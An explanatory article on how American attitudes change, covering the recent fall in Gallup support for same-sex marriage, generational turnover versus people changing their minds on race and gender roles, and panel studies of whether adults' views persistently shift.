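Gallup has asked about the legal recognition of same-sex marriage since 1996, when 27 percent of adults were in favour. Support reached 71 percent in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. In May 2026 it was 65 percent, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). The table adds Gallup's percentages for 2024, from *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.*, and for 2025, from *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling*.

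| | All adults | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71 | 55 | 73 | 87 |
| 2024 | 69 | 46 | 74 | 83 |
| 2025 | 68 | 41 | 76 | 88 |
| 2026 | 65 | 37 | 67 | 87 |

A six-point fall is small for polls of this size. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that Gallup interviewed 1,001 people in 2026, with a margin of error of plus or minus four points. The margin for a difference between two such polls is nearly six points. Measuring from the highest reading also makes any fall look larger.

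Still, the decline is unlikely to be chance. Each of the last three readings is lower than the one before. The share of adults who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell further, from 71 percent in 2022 to 62 percent in 2026. The 18-point drop among Republicans is too large to be sampling error, even if each poll included only about 300 Republicans. The nine-point drop among independents in the last year is much less certain, because their views had been steady until then.

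Republican support for same-sex marriage rose from 22 percent in 2004 to 55 percent in 2022, according to Gallup figures in *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026). More than half of that 33-point gain disappeared over the next four years.

#### Could turnover have done it?

At 1.7 percent a year, about 7 percent of adults are replaced in four years. The figure used here is 8 percent, in case Republicans are older than average. If every Republican who died had supported same-sex marriage, and every young person who took their place had opposed it, Republican support would have fallen by 8 points, but it fell by 18. At least 10 of those points must have come from something other than replacement, and in practice almost all 18 did, because the people who died were surely not all supporters.

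Among adults as a whole, turnover probably raised support. For 8 percent turnover to cause the six-point national fall by itself, newcomers would have to be 75 points less supportive than the people they replaced, but Gallup found younger adults more supportive than older ones in 2025. If turnover was still adding half a point a year, as it did to acceptance of same-sex relations from 2002 to 2018, it should have raised support by about two points between 2022 and 2026. Support within cohorts would then have fallen by closer to eight points than six.

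#### Could people have changed party instead?

Republicans in 2026 are not exactly the same people as Republicans in 2022. If supporters of same-sex marriage left the party and opponents joined it, support among Republicans would fall without anyone changing their mind.

If 55 of every 100 Republicans were supporters and nobody joined the party, about 29 supporters would have to leave for support to fall to 37 percent. That is more than half of the supporters and over a quarter of the party. If opponents joined and nobody left, the party would need 49 recruits for every 100 members. If 18 supporters left and 18 opponents joined, the party would stay the same size, but nearly a fifth of its members would have been replaced in four years.

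The national figure is a better test. National support doesn't change when a supporter stops calling himself a Republican and starts calling himself an independent, so party switching can't explain any of the six-point national fall. Switching should also have raised support among independents or Democrats, as supporters arrived and opponents left, but neither group's support was higher in 2026 than in 2022.

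Some people probably did switch parties. If Republicans are about 30 percent of adults, an 18-point fall among them lowers national support by 5.4 points. The six-point fall among independents would lower it by another two or three, bringing the total to slightly more than the national fall. Sampling error or a modest amount of party switching could explain the difference. Only a survey that followed the same people could show how much switching there was. But most of the fall must come from people who supported same-sex marriage in 2022 and no longer did in 2026.

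#### What the decline means for the explanations

The decline is a second test of the explanations for the rise. Same-sex marriage remained legal in every state during the decline. Contact probably did not fall, because the share of Americans who identify as gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender was still growing in Gallup's surveys in 2024. Legal marriage and contact may have kept support from falling further, but they were not enough to prevent the decline.

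Signals from political leaders are a better explanation, since the fall is concentrated in one party. Gallup notes that it came while conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity and inclusion programmes. However, Cox, Grace and Shields (2026) point out in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?* that moral acceptance of same-sex relations rose throughout Donald Trump's first term and fell only after 2022, under Joe Biden. They think many people concluded that gay Americans had gained a lot of influence and no longer needed help. In a 2021 Pew survey, six in ten Americans expected gay and lesbian people to gain influence under Biden. The share who said the country should do more for gay rights fell from half in 2020 to 39 percent in 2025.

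This explains a loss of enthusiasm for new measures better than it explains the Gallup results. Someone who thinks gay people have enough influence can still support their right to marry, but a net 18 percent of Republicans stopped supporting that right.

Conformity explains the fall in Republican support much better if people conform to their own party rather than to the country as a whole. With 71 percent of the country in favor, pressure to conform to national opinion should have kept Republicans supportive. But once leaders and fellow Republicans began to speak against gay rights, a Republican who supported same-sex marriage was again out of step with the party. Conformity can therefore speed up change in either direction, at least within a group.

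### Whether young people are becoming less accepting

In 2024, with support just below its peak, Gallup expected growth to resume "at some point in the coming decades", as long as younger adults and the generations after them stayed more supportive than their elders. Two years later, support was four points lower. This doesn't refute a forecast about decades, but it shows how little generational turnover changes support over a short period. At half a point a year, turnover would take twelve years to make up the six points lost since 2023, assuming no more adults changed their minds. The forecast also depends on what young people think, and the evidence on that is disputed.

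Much of the coverage draws on figures from a 2024 Pew survey, which the American Institute for Boys and Men published in a December 2025 report. Gay Express' *Young Men in Gen Z Show Declining Support for LGBTQ+ Rights* reports that 71 percent of men born in the 2000s thought same-sex marriage should be legal, compared with 77 percent of men born in the 1990s and 73 percent of men born in the 1980s. The headline of PinkNews' *Men under 24 returning to homophobic views of past generations, study suggests* (2026) is hard to justify from these figures, because the two-point difference from men born in the 1980s is negligible. Cox and colleagues read the same report as showing that the youngest men are about as liberal on same-sex marriage as older Millennials and much more liberal than men of the two generations before. Young women are more supportive than young men.

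Each new cohort of men used to be clearly more accepting than the last, but the newest one isn't. Turnover can still keep raising national support for a long time, because the newcomers are replacing people born in the 1930s and 1940s rather than people born in the 1990s.

A much larger study, *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026), points to a sharper turn. It analysed tests on seven subjects, including sexuality, that 2.5 million Americans took on the Project Implicit website between 2021 and 2024. In one part of the sexuality test, people place themselves on a scale from −3, a strong preference for gay people over straight people, to +3, a strong preference for straight people. In the other, the Implicit Association Test, they sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and the score depends on how much faster they are when "gay" shares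 a key with "bad" than when it shares one with "good".

Both measures had fallen steadily since 2007. From 2021 they rose, by about 10 percent on the scale and 9 percent on the speed test. The rise on the scale was small in absolute terms, less than one-hundredth of a point, because the average had already dropped from 0.61 in 2007 to 0.08 in 2021. The more important result is that the decline stopped, even though a forecast based on the earlier data had it continuing to zero.

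Averages for separate groups moved much more. The first two columns of figures come from the scale, and the last two from the speed test.

| | Scale, 2021 | Scale, 2024 | Speed test, 2021 | Speed test, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | −0.17 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Older | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Liberals | −0.38 | −0.45 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Conservatives | 0.82 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

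So the young moved further than the old. On the scale they went from a slight preference for gay people to almost exactly no preference, and on both measures they were still well below older respondents in 2024. Conservatives moved furthest on the scale, which agrees with Gallup's results by party. They became less favourable in 37 of the 41 states with enough data, and how strongly a state had voted for Trump in 2020 was unrelated to how much its average rose. This is further evidence that people followed others who shared their politics more than they followed their neighbours.

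Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that hostile ideas from online communities of young conservative men have spread to young people in general, including liberals and women. Their figures on sexuality support this for conservative women but not for liberals. Young conservative women became less favourable to gay people by 0.23 points on the scale, almost as much as young conservative men (0.27), while young liberals of both sexes became more favourable by about 0.12 points. The breakdown covers only liberals and conservatives, so it doesn't show how much young moderates contributed to the rise in anti-gay bias among young people as a whole.

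The test-takers are volunteers, many of them sent by a teacher or employer. Charlesworth and colleagues weighted the results to keep the mix of age, sex, race, education and politics constant from year to year, and the trends were similar for people who chose to take the test and people who were assigned it. But weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. The conservative students who took the test in 2024 may have differed from those who took it in 2021 in ways that don't reflect a change in conservative students generally.

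They also argue that cohort replacement can't explain the rise, since bias increased within generations. That is convincing for the older groups but less so for the young, whom the paper defines as under 20 in some places and under 25 in others. Someone who was nineteen in 2021 had left an under-20 group a year later, and by 2024 most of that group's members were new. Sorting people by birth year helps less than it should, because the youngest group in that analysis has no upper limit on birth year and keeps taking in new teenagers. The rise among the young could mean that people changed their minds between sixteen and nineteen, perhaps in a passing reaction to the politics of the time. It could also mean that those who turned sixteen in 2024 had different views from the start, which might be the beginning of a lasting cohort difference.

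Cox and colleagues wrote their article partly in reply to a newspaper essay in which Charlesworth presented these findings, and they see no collapse in support among the young. The two sides are mostly describing different things. Cox and colleagues compare how accepting young and old people are now, and the young are still more accepting on nearly every measure. Charlesworth and colleagues describe how attitudes have changed since 2021, with the young moving away from acceptance faster than any other age group in the comparison. Turnover would start to lower national support only if that trend continued until new adults were less accepting than the people dying at around eighty, and new adults are still much more accepting than they are.

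## Race and gender attitudes: what the surveys show

In 1973, about 65 percent of American adults said they would vote for a law letting homeowners refuse to sell to someone because of race. By 2024, fewer than 20 percent did. In *You Would Choose Now*, Downey tracks answers to this GSS question by year of birth. In 1973, almost 80 percent of people born in the 1900s and 1910s supported the law, and in 2024 fewer than 20 percent of people born in the 2000s did. Support also fell within cohorts, so turnover and changed minds both contributed to the decline, as they did to the wider fall in anti-black prejudice between 1972 and 1984.

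On housing, Downey finds that people born in 1960 are much more liberal than those born in 1900, but that cohorts born after 1960 hardly differ from one another. Hout (2022), in *America’s Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, places the end of the trend slightly earlier, at about the 1954 cohort. Opinion continued to shift because people of all ages kept changing their views, and because the people who were dying came from earlier, less liberal cohorts. By contrast, opposition to preferential hiring of Black people was about the same among people born in the 1940s and the 1970s, then fell steeply among those born later.

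Part of the national change on race came from changes in the makeup of the population other than generational turnover, rather than from people changing their minds. When Hout adjusted for respondents' ethnicity, education, immigration status and other characteristics, the liberal trends on race became noticeably smaller. He thinks this is because the Hispanic and Asian populations grew. White Americans' views changed too, but by less than the national figures did.

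The older questions may also make the change look deeper than it was. *Less is More* argues that pollsters rely on dated measures of prejudice, such as questions about stereotypes, which tempt people to give a respectable answer. But Downey points out that interracial marriages became more common as opposition to them fell, which suggests that much of the change was real.

Older forms of prejudice have not disappeared either. In *Prejudice, Bigotry, and Support for Compensatory Interventions to Address Black–White Inequalities*, Morgan (2022) pooled GSS data from 2014, 2016 and 2018. Among white respondents, 16.5 percent said they would oppose a close relative marrying a Black person, and 31 percent rated Black people as lazier than white people.

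### White Americans' views after 2012

Morgan tested whether white Americans' views changed faster after 2012 than turnover could explain. He fitted a model to the surveys from 2006 to 2012, when these views were fairly stable, and used it to project how the views would have moved afterwards if only the make-up of the white population had kept changing. He then subtracted the projection from the later survey results. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

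| White adults, 2012–2018 | Total fall | Fall left after subtracting the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Racial resentment | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Prejudice and bigotry | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Opposition to compensating for racial inequality | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The racial resentment scale includes questions about whether Black people should get ahead without special favours and whether they lack motivation. Turnover explains about 10 percent of the fall on this scale, 21 percent of the fall in prejudice and bigotry, and 5 percent of the fall in opposition to compensation. (Morgan's text says roughly 20 percent for resentment, but his table gives 10.)

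Unusually liberal new adults could not plausibly have produced the remaining 0.29 by themselves. Only about a tenth of adults are replaced in six years, so the newcomers would have had to be almost three standard deviations less resentful than projected.

Morgan thinks the campaign for racial justice was the likely cause. It drew more attention after a police officer shot Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014. The timing fits, but he has no direct evidence that the campaign was the cause.

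#### Whether the change was real

Survey answers can change without attitudes changing. Engelhardt (2021), in *Observational Equivalence in Explaining Attitude Change*, considers three ways this could have happened. White people may have become more careful about what they say to interviewers. Some may give the answer that fits their party, whatever they privately think. Or the questions may now measure something different.

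Engelhardt tested these three possibilities on the racial resentment questions in the American National Election Studies from 2000 to 2016. He looked at how each question relates to the underlying attitude they are all meant to measure. If people were only hiding their views, for example, answers to a question that was much more embarrassing to answer frankly should have shifted more than expected from the answers to the others. He found some signs of all three, but they were small and inconsistent, and he concluded that the change was genuine.

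This is good evidence against the simplest forms of the objection. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that social pressure shifted every answer by a similar amount, because that would look the same as a change in attitude. The data also end in 2016, when the fall Morgan measured was still under way.

Morgan also raises the possibility that prejudiced people increasingly refuse to take part in surveys. If 40 of 100 respondents hold some prejudiced view and 10 of them stop answering, the measured share falls from 40 to 33 percent without anyone changing their mind. The GSS pays reluctant people to take part and follows up with them at length, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

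#### Party loyalty

Between 2012 and 2018, racial resentment fell fastest among white Democrats, by about 0.12 standard deviations a year, compared with 0.06 among independents and 0.03 among Republicans. Some of the difference may come from people switching parties but, as with same-sex marriage, switching can't explain the overall decline across all three groups.

In the Niskanen Center's *How our politics changes our racial views and identities*, Engelhardt discusses other research in which white Americans' party often predicted later changes in their racial views better than those views predicted later changes of party. This is consistent with his finding that the change was real, since people can sincerely adopt a view because their party has adopted it.

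But such a view may not last if the party changes course. Republican support for same-sex marriage, for example, did not last. There are hints of a reversal on race too. Downey notes that in the most recent GSS data, fewer people seem to attribute racial inequality mainly to discrimination.

### Tests of implicit and explicit bias

The Project Implicit website has tracked racial attitudes every month since 2007, using the same preference scale and speed test as for sexuality. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes II*, Charlesworth and Banaji (2021) compared how different groups of test-takers changed in their attitudes towards sexuality, race and age from 2007 to 2016. Attitudes mostly moved in parallel between men and women, Black and white people, and people with more and less education, especially on the speed test. The main exceptions were young people and liberals, who moved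 towards neutrality faster than older people and conservatives.

In later work, Charlesworth and colleagues say that the most common pattern before 2020 was change within cohorts, with more change in the younger ones. This is roughly what the increasing persistence account predicts, and it fits poorly with the idea that attitudes change only through turnover.

By 2024, the average on the race scale had fallen from 0.31 to almost exactly zero, which means no preference between Black and white people. The speed test moved less, from 0.33 to 0.25. But anti-Black bias began to increase on both measures after 2021, and across the seven subjects in the study, the increases were generally larger among younger people. Young people may respond more strongly to social change, whether it raises or lowers bias.

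Racial bias also rose for about a year around 2016 before falling again. The newer rise has lasted longer, but it could still be temporary.

Downey finds another possible warning sign in the GSS, where people born after 1990 seem increasingly likely to say that Black people have worse jobs, income and housing because they have less inborn ability to learn. If this is right, the youngest adults are not the most egalitarian on every racial question.

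The survey's move online makes this hard to interpret, since the new method alone could make younger people look more prejudiced.

A similar alarm arose in the 1980s, when many people believed that young white adults were becoming more racist. *Young white adults* tested this belief using 12 questions on racial policy and found no decline in tolerance among the cohorts then coming of age. That is a reason to wait for more surveys before concluding that the cohort trend has reversed.

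### Gender roles: turnover, stall and recovery

Between 1972 and 1988, both generational turnover and change within cohorts moved Americans away from traditional views of gender roles. Turnover contributed steadily, while the effect of change within cohorts varied erratically from one survey to the next.

In Hout's figures, which run to 2018, each cohort born up to 1966 was more likely than the one before to reject the idea that men should earn the money while women look after the home. Each was also more confident that small children can bond with a working mother. The trend stopped there, and people born over the next thirty years held very similar views. Millennials resembled baby boomers in their views on feminism.

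Change within cohorts followed a different timetable. Views became more egalitarian until the mid-1980s, even though opinion on many other subjects was moving right. Support for equality then stalled or fell slightly before reaching its highest levels in the 2010s. The newest cohorts were no more egalitarian than people born in the late 1960s, so the recovery must have depended heavily on people changing their minds.

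Less deliberate associations seem to change much more slowly. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Charlesworth estimated that at past rates people would take at least 134 years to stop associating men with careers and women with family. Such forecasts deserve little trust, though, because the same research programme had forecast that bias on race and sexuality would keep falling after 2020, but it rose.

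#### What a stall does to turnover

A stall among new cohorts doesn't immediately stop turnover from changing a country's views, because new adults replace people born about sixty years earlier.

Suppose 40 percent of people born in 1930 reject traditional gender roles, and the share rises by one percentage point with each birth year until it reaches 76 percent for those born in 1966, then stays there. Suppose too that people become adults at 18 and die at 78, so one adult in sixty is replaced each year.

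| | New adults | People dying | Yearly effect of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76% | 42% | +0.57 points |
| 2026 | 76% | 58% | +0.30 points |
| 2044 | 76% | 76% | 0 |

Turnover would keep making the country more egalitarian for decades after the new cohorts stopped changing, but by less each year.

Now suppose that from 2026 only 66 percent of new adults are egalitarian, a drop of ten points. This could happen if support fell by 20 points among young men and stayed the same among young women. Turnover would still raise the national figure at first, by 0.13 points a year. Its effect would reach zero in 2034, when the people dying would be those born in 1956, who were also 66 percent egalitarian. After that, turnover would lower the national figure each year.

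Generational turnover does not always move attitudes in the same direction. For most of the twentieth century it made them more liberal, because each cohort was more liberal than the last on many questions. In a 2011 report for NORC, James Davis argued that this source of liberal change was slowly eroding.

### Comparing many questions at once

A few well-known issues could give a misleading picture of how opinion usually changes. In *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, Davis (2010) examined 178 GSS variables from 1975 to 2008 and concluded that cohort replacement was by far the strongest driver of change.

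The sociologists Stephen Vaisey and Omar Lizardo framed the comparison as a test of two theories that closely resemble the active updating and settled dispositions models. The first predicts mainly period effects and the second mainly cohort effects. New Savanna's *Is cultural change driven by your peers or, in effect, your death* (2018) reproduces their description of cultural durability, a measure based on how much of the variation over time comes from each kind of effect.

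The measure's accuracy depends on the method used to separate turnover from changed minds. *Cohorts and Cultural Change* (Vaisey 2023) uses a hierarchical age-period-cohort model, which tends to understate the importance of turnover, for the reason Fosse and Winship gave.

Hout avoids this problem by leaving age out and describing change between and within cohorts. He included every suitable GSS question asked at least four times over at least twenty years, which gave him 283 variables. He counted an answer as liberal if people who called themselves liberal were more likely to give it.

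The most recent cohorts were more liberal than the oldest ones on 62 percent of the opinion questions and more conservative on 5 percent. Within cohorts, views became more liberal on 51 percent and more conservative on 11 percent. The remaining questions either showed no trend or had no clear political lean. Generational turnover therefore moved opinion in a liberal direction more consistently than changed minds did.

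These percentages are shares of questions and don't measure how far opinion moved on each one. Hout also measured how much birth year and survey year each help predict people's answers, and birth year helped more on 69 percent of the 283 variables.

#### Turning Hout's figures into shares

The 69 percent figure doesn't show that turnover caused most of the change on those questions. Each survey includes adults born up to seventy years apart, while the surveys cover only 46 years. Because birth year varies more than survey year, it can predict more of the differences in people's answers.

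If support rises as much with each year of birth as with each survey year, turnover and changed minds contribute about equally. Hout's figure for cohorts will still be about 1.6 times his figure for periods, assuming the surveys are evenly spread over 46 years and respondents' ages have a standard deviation of 17 years. Turnover contributes more than changed minds only when the ratio is higher than that.

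On whether same-sex relations are wrong, Hout's figures are 0.20 for cohorts and 0.15 for periods, which implies that turnover contributed about 45 percent of the change. This matches Kranjac and Wagmiller's estimate from all four answer categories. On the male breadwinner question, the figures are 0.29 and 0.09, which implies that turnover contributed about two-thirds. On laws against housing discrimination, they are 0.19 and 0.13, which implies a little under half. These conversions are rough, partly because ups and downs that cancel out over time still raise the period figure.

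The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* found that turnover mattered more than changes within cohorts on six of eight GSS questions, and that its effect was about twice as large on average. The clearest case was support for banning communist books from public libraries, which fell from 42 percent of Americans in 1972 to a quarter by the late 2010s, even though views within each cohort hardly changed. Over that period, people born before 1928, who were by far the most likely to favour a ban, fell from 49 percent of the adult population to almost none.

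| Issue | Period | Study | Share of change due to turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning communist books | 1972 to late 2010s | The Economist | Almost all |
| Men as breadwinners | 1970s to 2018 | Converted from Hout | About two-thirds |
| Laws against housing discrimination | 1970s to 2018 | Converted from Hout | A little under half |
| Acceptance of same-sex relations | 1973–2018 | Kranjac and Wagmiller | 37 to 45% |
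| Opposition to same-sex marriage | 1988–2006 | Baunach | About one-third |
| White adults' prejudice and bigotry | 2012–2018 | Morgan | 21% |
| White adults' racial resentment | 2012–2018 | Morgan | 10% |
| White adults' opposition to compensating for racial inequality | 2012–2018 | Morgan | 5% |

Turnover's share of the change depends heavily on the period. Turnover happens at a fairly steady pace, so its share is small when many people are changing their minds and large when few are. Morgan's low figures come from six years of unusually fast change, so they don't show that turnover matters less for race than for gender over the long run.

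### Change among people over 60

Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007), in *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes*, challenged the stereotype that older people's views are inflexible or simply become more conservative. They looked for change within cohorts in midlife and beyond, where there would be almost none if people's views were fixed by middle age. Hout later looked for change within every cohort in the GSS.

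According to The Economist, support for same-sex marriage among people born from 1928 to 1945 rose from 20 percent in 2004 to 49 percent in the late 2010s. Almost all of them were at least 60 for most of that time. Support among people born after 1980 rose by 33 points, only slightly more than the older group's 29.

Many people in the older group must have changed their minds, because deaths can't explain the rise in support. Of every 100 members in 2004, 20 were supporters. For support to reach 49 percent without anyone changing their mind, 59 of the 80 opponents would have had to die and none of the supporters.

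This doesn't show that older people are always as open to changing their views as the young. On the question about communist books, people of every age kept their views for nearly fifty years. Older people can clearly change their minds, but on many subjects they have had little reason to.

### Why same-sex marriage is unusual

Changed minds also mattered a great deal for other issues. Same-sex marriage is unusual because large differences between cohorts and large changes within them moved opinion in the same direction for about 25 years. Most other questions have lacked either the large differences or the large changes.

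*Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds only minimal gaps between generations in the GSS, so turnover could do little to change overall views on abortion. Those views became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s, and more conservative again in the early 2000s before drifting back, and much of the change cancelled out. Cohorts differed widely on gender roles, but change within cohorts stalled for years.

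Support for legalising marijuana is the closest parallel to support for same-sex marriage. In 1973, half of the people born around 1954 wanted to legalise it, compared with 20 percent of all adults. Support fell in every cohort during the 1980s, then rose among people of all ages, from 17 percent of adults in 1987 to 67 percent in 2018. But people born after the 1950s differed little from those born in 1954, so new cohorts added less to this later rise than they did to the rise in support for same-sex marriage.

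How easily people can talk about a subject may also affect how opinion on it changes. *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* finds that opinion on such topics shifts more through younger generations replacing older ones. Americans argued openly about same-sex marriage in families, churches and elections, which gave many older people a reason to reconsider a view they might otherwise have kept for life.

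## Panel studies that follow the same people

Researchers who interview the same people only twice can't tell a lasting change of mind from a passing mood or a misread question. In the GSS panels, 2,259 people answered three times, about two years apart, whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape. Between the first and second interviews, 257 of them, or 11 percent, changed their answer. Researchers need the third interview to estimate how many of the 257 had changed their minds for good.

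### Two models of how adults answer

Kiley and Vaisey wrote the active updating and settled dispositions models as equations. In them, *y*ₜ is a person's answer in interview *t*, and *v*ₜ is everything that affects the answer at that time, such as the news, a recent conversation or a mistake in filling in the form.

active updating: *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ

settled dispositions: *y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ

*U* is the person's own baseline, which took shape before the study began.

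Suppose a survey asks a man whether working mothers can be as close to their children as other mothers, and he rates his agreement at 4 out of 10. The example of a new colleague with small children then raises his answer to 6. Under active updating, he will still answer 6 two years later unless something else changes his mind. Under settled dispositions, he will go back to 4 once the impression fades.

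Neither model specifies how much answers vary. A person with a settled disposition could give very different answers each time, as long as the answers scatter around the same point. Active updating also doesn't require careful reasoning, since people may pick up a new baseline from friends or habit.

### Why a third interview helps

The two models give different predictions for the third answer. Under active updating, the second answer is the best guide, and the first adds nothing because the second already includes whatever was lasting in it. Under settled dispositions, the first two answers are equally good guides to the person's baseline, so the best guess is based on their average. Kiley and Vaisey combined the two predictions in one formula:

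expected *y*₃ = α + φβ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)β*y*₁

φ (phi) is the share of the predictive weight given to the second answer, and the first answer gets the rest. If φ is 0.5, both count equally and there is no sign that changes lasted. The closer φ is to 1, the stronger the evidence that they did. β measures how consistent people's answers are. It is 0 if people answer at random and close to 1 if their earlier answers predict the third almost perfectly. The intercept, α, is a constant that the formula adds to everyone's prediction.

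For the abortion question, φ was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the questions in the study. The raw counts help explain this number. If nobody had changed their mind for good, about half of the 257 people who switched answers, or 129, should have repeated their new answer in the third interview.

To see why, suppose a woman normally says yes but says no in one of the three interviews. Her stray answer is equally likely to come first, second or third. If it comes first, she appears to switch to yes and stay there. If it comes second, she appears to switch to no and then go back. If it comes third, she isn't among the 257. Switches that last and switches that don't should therefore be equally common.

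147 people kept their new answer and 110 went back to their old one. Kiley and Vaisey subtracted 129 from 147 and concluded that about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, showed persistent change.

That subtraction probably gives too low a figure, because it counts half of all 257 switchers as keeping their new answer by chance. Only those who hadn't really changed their minds should be counted this way. If 37 people changed for good, the other 220 would split into 110 who kept the new answer and 110 who went back, which matches the counts exactly. By this estimate, 1.6 percent of respondents made a lasting change in two years, double the original estimate but still a small share of the 11 percent who switched.

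Such low rates of persistent change don't by themselves show that turnover matters more. If 1 percent of adults changed their minds for good every two years, all in the same direction, the national average would move by half a percentage point a year. That is as much as turnover added each year to acceptance of same-sex relations after 2002. Usually some people move each way, so the net effect is smaller.

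Measurement error also pulls φ towards 0.5. If an interviewer records someone's second answer wrongly, the first answer becomes useful again as evidence of that person's view, even if the person is an active updater. A few people who make very large, lasting changes can instead raise φ, even when most people have not moved.

### Results from the GSS panels

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 GSS questions about attitudes and behaviour, pooling three four-year panels that began in 2006, 2008 and 2010. For each question, they checked whether letting φ vary, rather than fixing it at 0.5, improved predictions of the third answer enough to justify the added complexity.

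Responses to 75 of the questions, about 40 percent, showed no sign of updating. These included many questions about abortion, civil liberties, race and gender. Responses to the other 108 showed some updating, but usually very little. Across all the questions, most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, less than 1 percent of respondents changed persistently on most questions, and no more than 5 percent did on any question. These figures would still be low if they were doubled, as in the abortion example.

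Change tended to persist most on questions where something outside the person kept it in place. People who start going to church, for example, make friends there who help keep them attending. Changes of political party were more likely to last than changes in how liberal or conservative people called themselves, perhaps because joining a party is more public.

Some answers changed because what people were asked about had changed. In the 2008 to 2012 panel, φ for confidence in the leaders of the executive branch was 0.95, because Barack Obama had become president between the first two interviews. In the 2010 to 2014 panel, when Obama was in office throughout, it was 0.57. Many people had probably kept the same standards for judging a president.

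Gay rights are the main exception among moral questions. All six questions showed updating, including those about same-sex marriage and civil liberties for gay people. This agrees with the large rise in acceptance within cohorts. Kiley and Vaisey think people updated because the issue was constantly in the news while leaders of both parties were changing their positions. Public attention is limited, so they expect only a few issues to change this way at a time.

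Answers to questions about racial stereotypes varied so much from one interview to the next that it is hard to call the views either settled or updating. Kiley and Vaisey doubt it is worth continuing to ask those questions in every survey.

#### A second test of the same panels

The first test only predicts the third answer from the first two, so it makes little use of people who give the same answer twice and then a different one. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) compares both models with the full pattern of answers. It also analyses each panel separately, which gives 536 combinations of question and panel.

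The settled dispositions model fitted better in 71 percent of these tests and active updating in 16 percent. In the rest, neither model fitted clearly better. Of the 176 questions that appeared in all three panels, 69 fitted the settled dispositions model better every time. Only three fitted active updating better every time, and none of them is a moral attitude: having a gun at home, reading a newspaper and going to a bar.

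These results look much more one-sided than the earlier ones, in which 108 of 183 questions showed updating, partly because the data were split. Each test had about a third as many people, so it was more likely to miss a change that only one person in a hundred makes. Vaisey and Kiley also stress that their method detects whether anyone is updating but doesn't measure how many people are.

### Adults under and over 30

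If people form their moral views in youth and then keep them, persistent change should be much more common among younger adults than older ones. Kiley and Vaisey looked for this difference on the 108 questions that showed updating, trying every age from 20 to 45 as the dividing line. They found a reasonably consistent difference on 22 of the questions.

Younger people updated more on 14 of the 22 questions. On several of these, people showed no sign of updating after the age of 30, as the impressionable years account predicts. These included whether most people can be trusted, how liberal or conservative people consider themselves, and whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die. On others, such as how much the government should spend on health care, people over 30 still updated, but less than younger people did, which fits increasing persistence better.

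On the other eight questions, older people updated more. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, and another was whether a person has the right to commit suicide after going bankrupt. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not have to think seriously about some of these matters until later in life.

The remaining 86 questions showed no consistent age difference, but this is only weak evidence that people stay open to changing their views throughout life. Adults under 30 are a minority of any national sample, and few people of any age changed persistently, so the data may have missed moderate differences. The youngest respondents were also already 18, and Kiley and Vaisey think people's views on most abortion questions had largely settled by that age.

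A major public event makes it easier to compare age groups, because it gives people of all ages a reason to reconsider at the same time. In *Generational Imprinting*, a 2025 working paper, Keskintürk studied white Americans' attitudes to the police after an officer killed George Floyd in 2020. The data came from five surveys that together cover 2016 to 2024. Democrats and independents became much less favourable towards the police. Younger people's attitudes changed most, and the change lasted among them but faded among older people.

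So the same event seems to have shifted older adults' attitudes only temporarily but given young adults a new baseline. This is fairly direct evidence of a cohort difference forming, but it concerns one attitude, and four years is too short to show that the young adults will keep their new view for life.

### Longer panels and slower change

Four years is also a short time in which to look for gradual change, as the sociologist Philipp Lersch objected in *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023). He analysed 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits, each covering between 3 and 36 years, from six long-running panels in Australia, Britain, Germany, Switzerland and the United States.

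In Lersch's model, each person has a starting point and a personal trend, which may rise, fall or stay flat, and their answers fluctuate around that trend. Unlike the active updating model, it allows early experiences to have delayed effects. For example, someone's childhood might influence their views on family life only once they have children.

*Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that Lersch's model fitted best on 297 of the 428 measures and the settled dispositions model on 112. The active updating model fitted best on none, and the results for the other 19 were inconclusive. Most measures therefore showed lasting change, contrary to the idea that adults only fluctuate around a fixed baseline.

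The changes were small, however, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations per decade. At that pace, a person whose views kept moving in the same direction from age 20 to 70 would shift by 0.35 standard deviations. White Americans' average racial resentment fell by almost as much between 2012 and 2018. Adults' views may usually drift slowly but move much faster in unusual periods.

Such slow drift also helps explain why shorter panels showed so little change. At 0.07 standard deviations per decade, the shift over four years is less than 0.03, which is very hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation.

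#### Measuring how much change matters

Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, argue that it is more useful to ask how large lasting changes are compared with the differences that already exist between people. In their view, the two sides' question of whether people change at all is unhelpful, because with enough people and enough years, researchers will find some lasting change on almost any subject.

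Lersch's model, fitted to 609 measures from seven panels, splits the variation in answers into three parts. Stable differences between people typically made up 55 to 70 percent. Lasting change in individuals during the panel made up 3 to 8 percent. The remaining 22 to 37 percent was fluctuation and error.

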